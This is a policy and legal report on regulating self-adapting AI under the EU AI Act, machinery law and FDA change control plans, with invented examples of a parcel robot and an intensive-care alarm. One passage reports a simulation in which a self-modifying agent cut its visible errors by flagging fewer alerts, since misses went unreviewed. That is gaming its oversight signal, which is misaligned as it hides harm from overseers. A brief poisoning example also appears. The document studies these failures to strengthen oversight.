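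The narrow reading seems to fit the wording better. A frozen model does not evolve, and if the category covered every machine-learning safety function, the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing to "machine learning approaches". The Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system also connect adaptiveness with learning in use, though they interpret a different law. However, the wide reading takes more account of the risk. Until official guidance or a court settles the point, a cautious developer would plan for outside assessment of frozen models too.

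If the parcel robot learns a speed limit from passers-by and that limit is there to protect pedestrians, the limit falls into the category on either reading. A frozen neural network that keeps the robot off the road falls into it only on the wide reading. The developer might avoid the category by giving the safety function to a simple monitor without machine learning, as in Diemert and Weber's Type 0.

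The phrase also matters because AI in a machine is high-risk under the AI Act only if the machine needs outside assessment. The narrow reading would therefore seem to exempt most frozen models in machines from the AI requirements that the Commission must write into machinery law.

### Software updates in vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156, from 2021, covers software updates in road vehicles. Under it, an authority approves both the vehicle and the carmaker's process for managing updates. The carmaker must determine and record whether each update affects anything the authority checked when it approved the vehicle type. If an update does, the carmaker must apply for an extension of the approval or a new one. An identification number links the software to its approval, and an inspector can compare the number in the car with the carmaker's records. The carmaker must also tell the owner what an update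 is for.

A number like this would be useful for the parcel robot, because an inspector could stop one in the street and find out which software it was running. But the rules concern updates from the maker, and they define an update as a package that brings software to a new version. A car that adjusted its own model would produce no package, so it could keep the same number while its behaviour changed.

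### Many small changes

If the robot's learned speed limit starts at 4 km/h and rises by 2% a month, after two years it will be

4 × 1.02^24 ≈ 6.4 km/h

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the robot then needs about 2.6 times as much room to brake. Few people would call any single 2% step substantial.

Article 3(23) refers back to the initial conformity assessment, which suggests that the developer should compare 6.4 km/h with what that assessment covered, not with last month's limit. But when the limit drifts slowly, nobody has a reason to make that comparison on any particular day. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of smaller updates has become substantial in total, but also warns about the burden and generally wants routine changes left alone. Apple and Microsoft, among others, supported the series that includes Schnurr's paper, though they bear no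 responsibility for its content. For a robot that works among pedestrians, comparing a few safety measurements with their original values once a year does not seem a heavy burden.

The developer also has an interest in whether a change needs a new approval. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, studied rules for the most capable AI models, particularly when companies use them internally. They found that EU rules require a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but let the developer decide what is material. Delivery robots are very different from these models, but their developers have a similar reason to decide that a change is not material, because that saves the cost of an assessment.

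A change to one product can also affect another. In one of Schnurr's invented cases, a hospital links four AI systems from different suppliers. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first system's supplier releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but it changes the scores the ward system receives, which may make that system worse at spotting patients in trouble. The ward system itself has not been modified, and it is unclear who should have checked it. A supplier's update at least has a date, but if the first system had recalibrated itself, the hospital might not know that anything had changed.

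### Is it still the same system?

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into low and high priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the developer retrains it overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness by age, and introduces a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable and the developer insists the system is the same, but many clinicians consider it a different one and want a full re-assessment.

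Ferrario proposes a criterion for such disputes, offered as a conceptual tool rather than a tested procedure. A system remains the same if it keeps its intended function, the same set of requirements for working properly, and the same measured level of meeting them. By this criterion, the hospital has a new system unless the first assessment provided for the fairness and explanation requirements that the developer added. This is more useful than asking whether the code has changed, because it gives an auditor specific things to compare. Taken literally, though, it would count any measurably improved system as a new one. Ferrario also combines the requirements into one overall level, so a gain elsewhere could hide a drop in safety. An authority that adopted the criterion would do better to set a minimum for each requirement.

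The same question arises for two copies of one product. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no criterion of its own for when two systems count as the same at a given moment, and largely leaves this to other product rules. Suppose parcel robots of one model have learned different speed limits in different districts, and one knocks somebody over. The authority investigating the accident would need to know whether its findings apply to every robot of that model or only to those that learned the same limit.

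### Changes that people cannot trace

Even a permitted change can mislead the people who work with a system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases in which users cannot explain why the same input now produces a different output. A clinician learns from experience when to rely on a system, but after an update that experience may no longer be a reliable guide. Sometimes the change has no usable record, or it has one that the clinician cannot reach in time or understand. The AI Act doesn't solve this problem because many changes that matter to users fall well below the threshold for a new assessment.

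Announcing every change would overload people, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling each group of users only about changes that exceed a set threshold. This could work for hospital staff or the courier firm, but it cannot work for pedestrians, who receive no notices from the robot's developer. To protect them, the developer would have to keep certain behaviour constant, such as how the robot gives way.

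Records also matter after an accident. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift truck whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague. In their example, the driver and safety representative have no record that would let them establish what went wrong. The example does not assume that the forklift has changed since it left the factory. If it had, an investigator would also need to know which version of the brake software was running.

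*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, April 2026) reaches the most severe conclusion, that high-risk AI agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. AI agents plan and carry out chains of actions with little human involvement, and the paper studies them mostly in office settings such as recruitment and customer service. It also reports that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on behaviour that changes at runtime.

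Their conclusion does not rule out all drift. A developer may be able to show that each change stayed within the assessed limits, as Article 43(4) requires, but only if the changes can be traced. This is a legal opinion that no court has ruled on, but the reasoning is hard to dispute, and it applies to a robot that learns on the pavement as much as to an office agent. Freezing the model does not guarantee compliance either. Nannini and colleagues count an agent's accumulated memory as adaptiveness, and memory can change behaviour while the model's parameters stay the same.

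### Fixed limits and recorded versions

Developers can answer much of this criticism by setting fixed limits on change and storing a version number with every decision. The limits have to cover combinations of settings. For example, the robot might be allowed to learn any speed from 3 to 6 km/h and any following distance from 0.5 to 1.5 metres behind a pedestrian. If it takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 0.4 metres to stop at 3 km/h and 1.2 metres at 6 km/h. At 6 km/h, following 0.5 metres behind is dangerous if the pedestrian stops suddenly, even though both values are within their own ranges.

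In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) argues for a stricter limit. A self-changing agent should never alter its model's parameters, only its instructions, its rules for using tools and the way it combines tested components, because a reviewer can read those changes line by line. Each change must pass a test, which Akhtyamov calls a gate, and the system must write a record before putting the change into use.

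Akhtyamov tried this in a simulation of a lender that screens alerts about possible risks. The gate has two conditions. The reduction in the targeted type of error must be statistically significant, and the new version may get wrong no more than 0.5% of the past cases that the old version got right. For example, the old version might wrongly flag 100 of 1,000 harmless alerts, and a new version might clear 40 of those but wrongly flag 10 others. The net improvement is (40 − 10)/1,000, or 3 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of about 1.6, so the new version meets the first condition. It fails the second because it wrongly flags 10 (1.1%) of the 900 alerts that the old version got right.

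In 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of the 144 increased errors on past cases that Akhtyamov had held back for checking. Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a check that accepted any change that reduced the visible errors. With this check, the system admitted 309 harmful changes, and in 49 of the 90 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of the alerts it should have flagged. This happened because analysts reviewed every flagged alert but only 5% of the cleared ones. This exposed false alarms but hid most misses, so the system reduced the visible errors by flagging fewer alerts.

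A parcel robot could go wrong in the same way. Its log records every unnecessary stop but may not record that the robot nearly brushed against somebody. If the robot learns from that log, it will stop less often.

The experiment supports using a gate, but its conditions were very different from those of a machine working among people. The data were synthetic, the simulated agent followed fixed rules instead of using a language model, and the set of available components always included the right replacement. In the hardest version of one task, the gate blocked the correct change in half the runs. People also had to update the rule that defined a right answer, because the gate rejected every change it tested against the old rule.

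Akhtyamov acknowledges that, under this limit, the system cannot learn anything that instructions and existing components cannot express. A parcel robot, for example, could not retrain its edge finder to recognise red kerbs and would have to wait for an update from its maker. The records also show only what the system changed about itself. If it relies on a model that another company hosts, that company can change the model without any entry appearing in the log.

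## Can a regulator approve future changes in advance?

A regulator can approve future changes in advance if the developer can describe the changes and the tests precisely enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has worked on this since 2019. A developer can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with a device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the developer can make the planned changes without applying again. The published evidence on these plans concerns updates from the developer, not devices that learn in use.

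### From locked algorithms to planned changes

A locked algorithm keeps the same parameters after release, however many patients it is used on. US rules encouraged locking because a developer must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. An algorithm that retrained itself every night could therefore need a new application every day.

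*A decade of review in global regulation and research* traces advance approval to a 2019 FDA discussion paper, which proposed that developers specify changes to an algorithm before release. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise such plans in section 515C of the main US law on food, drugs and devices. The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

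Under the current version, if the plan lists a change and the developer makes it exactly as prescribed, the developer only has to document it, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Any other change falls under the ordinary rules and usually requires a new application. The guidance is not binding, but departing from an authorised plan can make it illegal to sell the device, and the FDA can then seek its seizure or a court injunction.

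A device whose AI model is locked can still be self-adaptive. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an ultrasound assistant that adjusts the scanner's settings during an examination while its AI model stays fixed. The debate over "locked" and "adaptive" medical algorithms is about changes to the model, so it doesn't cover every change in a device's behaviour.

### The three parts of a plan

The plan begins by describing the intended changes. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the developer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of camera, and improving results for a group of patients on whom the developer previously had too little data. The device must keep its intended use. The developer also has to state how often changes will happen, whether software or people will install them, and whether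 every device will get the same version or each hospital will get its own.

The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The developer has to set the pass mark in advance and keep the test data away from the people and programs that train the model. The tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If a change fails for reasons the developer cannot resolve, the developer must record the failure and leave the change out. The protocol also covers how users will hear about an update and how the developer will monitor the device afterwards.

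The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect each other, and what happens if the developer makes all of them. This should reveal dangerous combinations, such as changes to both the parcel robot's speed and its following distance.

### An intensive-care alarm with numbers

One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors the heart signal, blood pressure and oxygen level of intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The developer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. The FDA uses letters in place of figures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the original software catches 90% of emergencies (its sensitivity), and the plan requires the retrained version to catch at least 85% in every age group. The FDA's example sets only an overall limit, not one for each age group.

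After retraining, false alarms fall from six to four per bed per day, and the test gives these results:

| Patients | Emergencies in the test | Caught | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults under 65 | 600 | 552 | 92% |
| Adults 65 and over | 300 | 273 | 91% |
| Children | 100 | 82 | 82% |
| All | 1,000 | 907 | 90.7% |

The new version is better overall on both counts and would have passed if only an overall minimum applied, but the developer is not allowed to release it because it misses too many emergencies in children.

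Suppose the developer adds more data on children, retrains the model again, and this time it catches 88 of the 100 emergencies in a fresh test. That is above the floor, but with only 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 93%. A stricter plan would require the lower end of the interval to exceed 85%. The test would then need about 350 emergencies in children for a model with a true sensitivity of 90% to have a four-in-five chance of passing. Few developers may have that many, so a strict floor in every group can block a good update for lack of data. A regulator has to decide whether it is worse to approve a bad update or to delay a good one, and for an alarm in intensive care it should probably accept the delay.

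The plan also has to specify which earlier version each update must match. If each update is compared only with the version before it, small losses can add up, like the small increases in the parcel robot's speed limit. The FDA's example avoids this by measuring the margin from the original device.

In another version of the example, the developer finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts. The plan contains no tests for predictions, so the developer has to apply again before advertising this ability.

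### How many devices have a plan

Most AI medical devices do not have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 FDA authorisations of AI devices up to June 2026, from 559 groups of manufacturers, with about three quarters for radiology. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, from the trade association RAPS, reports on a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who examined the use of these plans between 2023 and 2025. They found that most manufacturers of AI devices do not use them, and called this a "missed opportunity" to improve performance.

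Officials stressed in the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that plans are optional. A developer also has a reason to drop a plan during the review, since the FDA may authorise the device without it if problems with the plan remain. For a company that mainly wants to start selling, this may be the quickest way to get the device authorised. Low use therefore doesn't show that plans work badly, but it does mean that experience with them is limited.

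The evidence suggests that no authorised device yet learns in use without a human release step, although nobody appears to have checked every device. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the US market were locked. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on AI agents for medical imaging up to June 2026 and described self-improvement in clinical use as an aspiration.

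The FDA has not ruled out approving future changes in advance. Its guidance covers changes that software installs automatically and suggests that developers limit the range of such changes, but it does not specify how wide that range may be. US quality rules also require developers to review and approve changes to a device's design. A developer might meet that requirement by approving the procedure for making changes instead of each change, but the FDA would have to accept this.

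The boundaries are hardest to write for generative AI, because a general-purpose language model can produce a very wide range of answers. *FDA Perspective*, a set of slides on mental health devices (Guerrieri, 2025), lists unanswered questions, including how specific a plan for such a device can be and what limits automatic updates would need. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026) and asked for comments, so it has not yet settled its approach.

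### Versions in Britain, Japan and elsewhere

Britain's medicines and devices agency (the MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada have jointly issued five guiding principles for these plans, according to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Guidance on AI Medical Devices*. Under the principles, plans should be narrow, transparent, and based on risk and evidence, and should cover the product's whole life. The principles help a developer write one plan for several countries, but they do not by themselves allow anyone to skip a new approval.

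Japan has had a legal route for approving changes in advance since 2020, two years before section 515C. The Japanese authority confirms a plan for changes, and the developer then notifies the authority of each change instead of seeking a new approval. In the United States, the developer normally only keeps a record of each change. The Japanese arrangement seems better suited to products that change often, because the authority at least knows which version is in use.

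The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national authorities coordinate their rules, completed its own document on predetermined change control plans in August 2026. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, it sets out principles for authorities that want to introduce these plans and the main elements a plan should contain. The document covers only software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Section 515C applies to every kind of device, although the FDA's guidance for devices without AI was still a draft in May 2026. The EU's counterpart is Article 43(4) of the AI Act, which exempts changes from a new assessment if the developer specified them at the first one.

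### Does performance drift after release?

The main medical argument for advance approval is that a locked algorithm becomes outdated. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) explains that image-reading models are sensitive to small changes in their input. Unlike a radiologist, a locked model cannot adjust when a hospital buys a new scanner, changes how it processes images, or starts treating different patients.

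Approval has often been too slow to keep up with changes to these systems. González and colleagues cite a July 2023 count in which only seven of 35 European assessment bodies offered an audit within a year, and a finding that only 2% of FDA-authorised AI devices had reported an update with new data. Both figures predate the FDA's final guidance. The second covers only what developers reported, and it doesn't show that the other 98% of devices needed an update.

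There is good evidence that models perform worse on unfamiliar data. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, a study of a research model for skin cancer, found that the model's probabilities became less reliable when the group of patients changed, and that a simple local correction did not dependably fix this. Fibresolve, an authorised device, also performed worse in a later study than in development. It analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In the development data, it detected the disease in 67% of patients who had it. In the later study, of 300 patients, it detected 41%, or 55% when the analysis included only the high-quality scans for which it is intended.

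But these studies compare sets of patients and don't measure whether one device gets worse over the years. Such direct evidence is scarce for authorised devices. González and colleagues acknowledge that many products were too new to have shown a critical decline. The FDA also seems to lack an agreed way to measure such a decline. Guerrieri warns that changes in performance can be hard to identify, and in 2025 the agency asked the public how to evaluate AI devices in real use.

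One difficulty is that developers may not know the right answer for months. In the Fibresolve study, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. A developer monitoring the device in hospitals would often need about seven months to find out that it had been wrong, and a version that learned in use would wait just as long for reliable examples.

Retraining can also cause new errors. A model that trains only on recent cases may lose what it learned from earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A plan should therefore require tests on old data, to catch forgetting, and on new data, to check whether the update has corrected the drift.

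### One update made under a plan

Fibresolve's developer has published a test of a second version that it built under its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares this version with the one that the FDA authorised in 2024. Some of the researchers work for the company. A plan can evidently cover more than routine retraining, since the developer made this update by adding a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, while keeping the original for patients without those data.

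The update had to detect the disease in more than 30% of patients who had it (sensitivity) and correctly rule it out in more than 80% of those who didn't (specificity). Testing also had to show that the update was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the original on either measure. Among the 300 patients, the update detected the disease in 37 of the 83 who had it, compared with 34 for the original. It correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217, compared with 188 for the original. The update passed, but the improvement is small enough to be due to chance.

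The 30% floor was stricter in this test than it looks, because sensitivity had to be significantly above 30%. With 83 patients and the usual 5% level, a version had to find about 33 of them (40%), only one fewer than the original did. The same floor becomes looser as the test grows. With 830 patients, a version would have to find only about 33% of them. An authority should therefore ask what a limit would permit in the largest test the developer might run.

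Among patients whose lung capacity was still near normal, both versions found only 11.8% of those with the disease, which the overall figures don't show. A minimum detection rate of 30% in every group, like the one for the intensive-care alarm, would have blocked both the update and the original. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues treat the subgroup results as exploratory because some groups were small.

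The age of the test data is a more serious problem. The scans came from registries and clinical trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018, and the developer tested both versions on the same 300 patients. This makes the comparison fair, but results on old scans cannot show whether either version works well on the scanners and patients of 2026, or whether the update corrected any drift. If the developer keeps using the same patients, a later version may also pass by luck, like one of many candidate networks for the water heater. The FDA asks developers to explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data. An authority could turn this into a fixed rule, for example by requiring a third of the test cases to be less than two years old.

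Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that the plan gets improvements to patients much sooner, because adding them to an authorised product could previously take years. This is plausible, but they did not measure the time saved. Because the gain in accuracy is so small, a faster release would probably benefit patients only slightly.

### What outsiders can check

When a developer makes changes according to its plan, the FDA does not intend to review them again, even if the developer later applies for something else. The developer runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed. Doctors and independent researchers could provide a further check, but only if they know what the plan allows.

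The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests and the performance a new version must reach. It also recommends that the device's instructions mention the plan and describe the changes made so far. But developers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and a limit that nobody outside the company and the FDA has seen could be very loose.

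The original device may also be a weak standard of comparison. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined 717 radiology devices with public documents and found that only 33 (5%) had undergone prospective testing, in which researchers plan the study before following patients as they come in. A promise that an update will be no worse than the original gives little assurance if nobody knows how well the original works in a hospital.

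Authorities could reduce the secrecy with little downside by requiring developers to publish the limits and test results for every update. Fibresolve's developer has published both while keeping the model's detailed design and training procedure secret.

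## What must developers do under the law, and from when?

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk AI system must assess its risks, control its data, keep records, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after release. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A separate regulation covers machinery. Until these duties begin, people near a self-adaptive product rely mainly on older safety law and on new liability rules, which apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026.

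Nearly all these rules apply equally to products that change themselves and products that their makers update. Only a few provisions mention learning during use. Most of what adaptation adds to the other duties has to be inferred from their wording.

### Duties before release

AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archive copy of the law as first adopted, lists all the duties, and the 2026 amendments changed few of them. An invented version of the intensive-care alarm, which retrains itself every night on data from its own ward, can illustrate these duties. If medical device law requires an outside assessment of this alarm, the Act will apply to it directly.

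The developer must first decide which parts of a product are high-risk. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, AI used only for convenience or to optimise performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger somebody. Many managing systems are built to optimise performance. The parcel robot's managing system, for example, is meant to increase deliveries per hour. But if it also adjusts the robot's distance from pedestrians, its failure could injure them, so it should count as a safety component.

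The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online edition of the current text, describes risk management as a continuous process over the system's whole life. Developers must identify foreseeable risks, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, add any risks found in monitoring data, and reduce them all to an acceptable level. One foreseeable risk is that the learning alarm might wrongly learn that emergencies are rarer at night if short-staffed night nurses leave more alarms unanswered. In its answers to developers' questions, the European Commission says that developers should anticipate how a high-risk system will evolve. Developers must also test the system before release against thresholds fixed in advance, but Article 9 neither sets those thresholds nor requires a new test each time the system changes itself.

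Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's parameters, which seems to include whatever the alarm learns from on the ward, even though nobody prepares those data by hand. A ward that treats two children a month cannot supply representative data on children, so the developer might have to stop the alarm from adjusting itself for groups the ward rarely treats. Since 2026 the Act has also let developers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but they must delete the data once they have corrected it. An alarm that keeps learning can become biased again, and the developer would then need new data for another check.

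The technical documentation has to show that the system complies. The developer writes it before release, updates it, and keeps it available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. For a model that changes every night, the developer can document the learning method, its limits and the tests, and store enough data to reconstruct the version that ran on a particular night.

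High-risk systems must also record events automatically. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help to identify situations that could create a risk or result in a substantial modification. This may be the most useful duty for self-adaptive systems, because a log can be the only trace of a change. Developers and deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, but the minimum is six months, which is too short to expose slow drift. After the parcel robot's two years of small increases, the last six months of logs would show its speed limit rising from 5.7 to 6.4 km/h, but not the original 4 km/h.

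In the instructions for use, the developer must tell the deployer how accurate the system is, what could reduce that accuracy, and which changes the developer determined in advance. A single accuracy figure soon becomes outdated if the system learns. The developer could instead declare a minimum, such as detecting 85% of emergencies in every age group.

For human oversight, the developer has to design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and stop it in a safe state. If the alarm's limits change as it learns, somebody has to tell the staff. If the alarm has to be stopped, returning it to the version that passed the first assessment is probably safer than switching it off, which would protect nobody.

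The Act's most direct rule on learning in use is in the European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. Suppose that the alarm learns from its own log, which marks an event as an emergency only if the alarm sounded. If the alarm catches 90 of 100 emergencies, the log records the other ten as stable patients. The next version trains on these errors and may miss more patients of the same kind. If each new version missed a tenth of the emergencies that the previous one caught, the alarm would catch 90, then 81, then about 73, while its log showed no misses. The developer can prevent this by labelling events using another source, such as doctors' diagnoses.

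Article 15 also requires consistent performance throughout the system's life, which should cover drift unrelated to bias. Taken literally, this would forbid a learning system from improving, so the sensible reading is that performance must not fall below the declared level. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions and read them as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance.

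Developers must also guard against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. An attacker can poison a locked model only by reaching the data its developer trains it on, but a system that learns in use is exposed for as long as it runs. For example, teenagers might teach a parcel robot to pass closer to people by standing in its way every afternoon.

Finally, the developer needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data and modifications, with a statement of who is responsible for what. The Act does not say who should review changes a system makes to itself. It would make sense for the procedures to name a person who can reverse those changes.

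### Duties after release

The developer must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still complies. According to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this monitoring is key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that continue to learn. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interactions with other AI systems. That would include the interaction in Schnurr's hospital, where one supplier's update changed the scores that another supplier's system received. The Commission was supposed to prescribe a template for monitoring plans by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin, to publish guidance with a voluntary template.

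A developer who has reason to think a system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If copies of the alarm have learned different things in different hospitals, the developer first has to find out which copies are affected.

The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to a person's health. They must report as soon as a link with the system is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, the Act requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries.

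During an investigation, the developer must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the incident's causes. An alarm that retrains itself overnight could overwrite the evidence before anyone has looked at it. The developer should therefore copy the model and stop it learning as soon as they hear of an incident.

### The timetable since July 2026

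Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have started.

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New liability rules cover products marketed after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
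| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on post-market monitoring |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products, and AI requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Developers seem not to have to report any incidents until the rule that makes a system high-risk applies. The amendment postponed that rule but not the article on incident reporting, so the starting date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, 2 August 2026, is still formally correct.

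Products already on sale get a longer exemption. If a developer markets the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, the developer can keep selling new units of that type, and the Act does not apply to them until the design changes significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline.

It is unclear how this exemption works for a system that changes itself. Suppose a private hospital buys the learning alarm in July 2028. Its developer could argue that the nightly changes do not alter the design, because the design is the learning method. The alarm could then change for years without coming under the Act. A developer who releases an update that improves an ordinary alarm might lose the exemption, and so has a reason to hold the update back. The Commission could reduce this problem by stating that a large change in behaviour counts as a change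 in design, whether a person or the system itself made it.

### Machinery

Lawmakers exempted machinery from most of the AI Act because manufacturers would otherwise have faced two overlapping laws. The Commission must transfer the Act's requirements into machinery law through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by the Parliament and the Council. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

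The delegated act must reflect the requirements on everything from risk management to robustness, as well as those on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. It does not have to reflect the AI Act's duties for deployers, so a courier firm with a fleet of parcel robots could end up with fewer duties than a hospital with one alarm that learns.

Between January 2027 and August 2028, machines that learn will already be subject to the Machinery Regulation. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could arise as a machine's "self-evolving" behaviour develops as they intended. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. It must be built so that neither it nor its operators can change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. It must store data on its safety-related decisions for a year, and a record of safety software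 uploaded after sale for five years. The five-year record would cover the manufacturer's updates but not necessarily changes the machine makes itself.

These rules already limit what the parcel robot may learn. The main additions in 2028 will be the AI Act's detailed requirements for data, monitoring and incident reports.

### Which standards exist

Developers usually prove compliance by following a harmonised standard, a European technical standard whose reference appears in the Official Journal. The law then presumes that they meet the requirements the standard covers. The first such standard for high-risk AI is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced its reference on 19 October 2026, and no others seem to have followed by early December. EN 18286 can help a developer organise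 the review of changes, but it covers companies' procedures and cannot establish how much a particular alarm may safely learn.

For cybersecurity, developers can rely in part on the Cyber Resilience Act, because the AI Act now accepts systems that meet that law's security requirements. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first standard for that law to 18 November 2026. Developers can also use international standards as evidence, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI in organisations, ISO 10218 on industrial robots and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, but these do not by themselves create a presumption that a system complies with the AI Act.

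How industry and other interested parties write these standards is in dispute. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about the process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Outside assessment bodies also need to prepare. They will apply for approval under a new set of codes, including one for AI systems that "learn from their environment". This should let an authority check whether a body has the expertise to assess a learning alarm. Bodies that already assess medical devices may also assess the AI in them, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

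### Was the delay justified?

The European Commission argued for postponement because countries were late in designating authorities and assessment bodies, and because standards and guidance were missing. This argument is serious, because developers who need an outside certificate cannot get one until there is a body to issue it. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards, but for high-risk AI they can do so only if standards or official specifications cover all the Act's requirements. Without these, more developers would have to wait for outside assessment. The delay also gives the Commission time to remove duplicated duties.

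The postponement is 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in products, but it leaves a longer gap in protection because designs first sold during those months also gain the exemption. The gap is probably widest for stand-alone systems, since medical devices and machines must still comply with their own safety laws.

The case for delay is much stronger for outside assessment than for logs and incident reports. A developer does not need a harmonised standard to store six months of logs or report a death. Lawmakers could have started those duties on time and postponed the rest.

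The standards may also be late again, as there is only one harmonised standard with a year to go. The Commission had proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that standards were available, with a final date in case they never were. The adopted law instead sets fixed dates, which make planning easier but will not move if the standards are late.

### When the deployer changed the behaviour

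Deployers have their own duties under the AI Act. The hospital must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the alarm, monitor it, and suspend its use if it may be dangerous. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

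Suppose the hospital makes the alarm less sensitive, within the range the instructions allow, and the alarm then misses an emergency. The developer offered and assessed that range, so it should answer for the range's safety. If the hospital instead bypasses a lock to go outside the range, it breaks its duty to follow the instructions. It also becomes the provider if the change is a substantial modification.

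Responsibility is less clear when data caused the change. The alarm might learn from six months on an adult ward, then miss emergencies after the hospital moves it to a children's ward. The hospital chose the wards and controlled the data, but the developer built an alarm that could get worse at detecting emergencies in children without anybody noticing. The hospital becomes the provider only if it "makes" the modification, and the Act does not settle who that is when a system modifies itself.

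The more convincing reading is that the developer remains responsible as long as the hospital followed the instructions, because only the developer can limit what the alarm can learn. Developers could respond by filling the instructions with prohibitions, such as a ban on moving the alarm between wards, so an authority should ask whether a busy hospital could realistically follow them. The European Commission says it is preparing guidelines on this division of responsibility.

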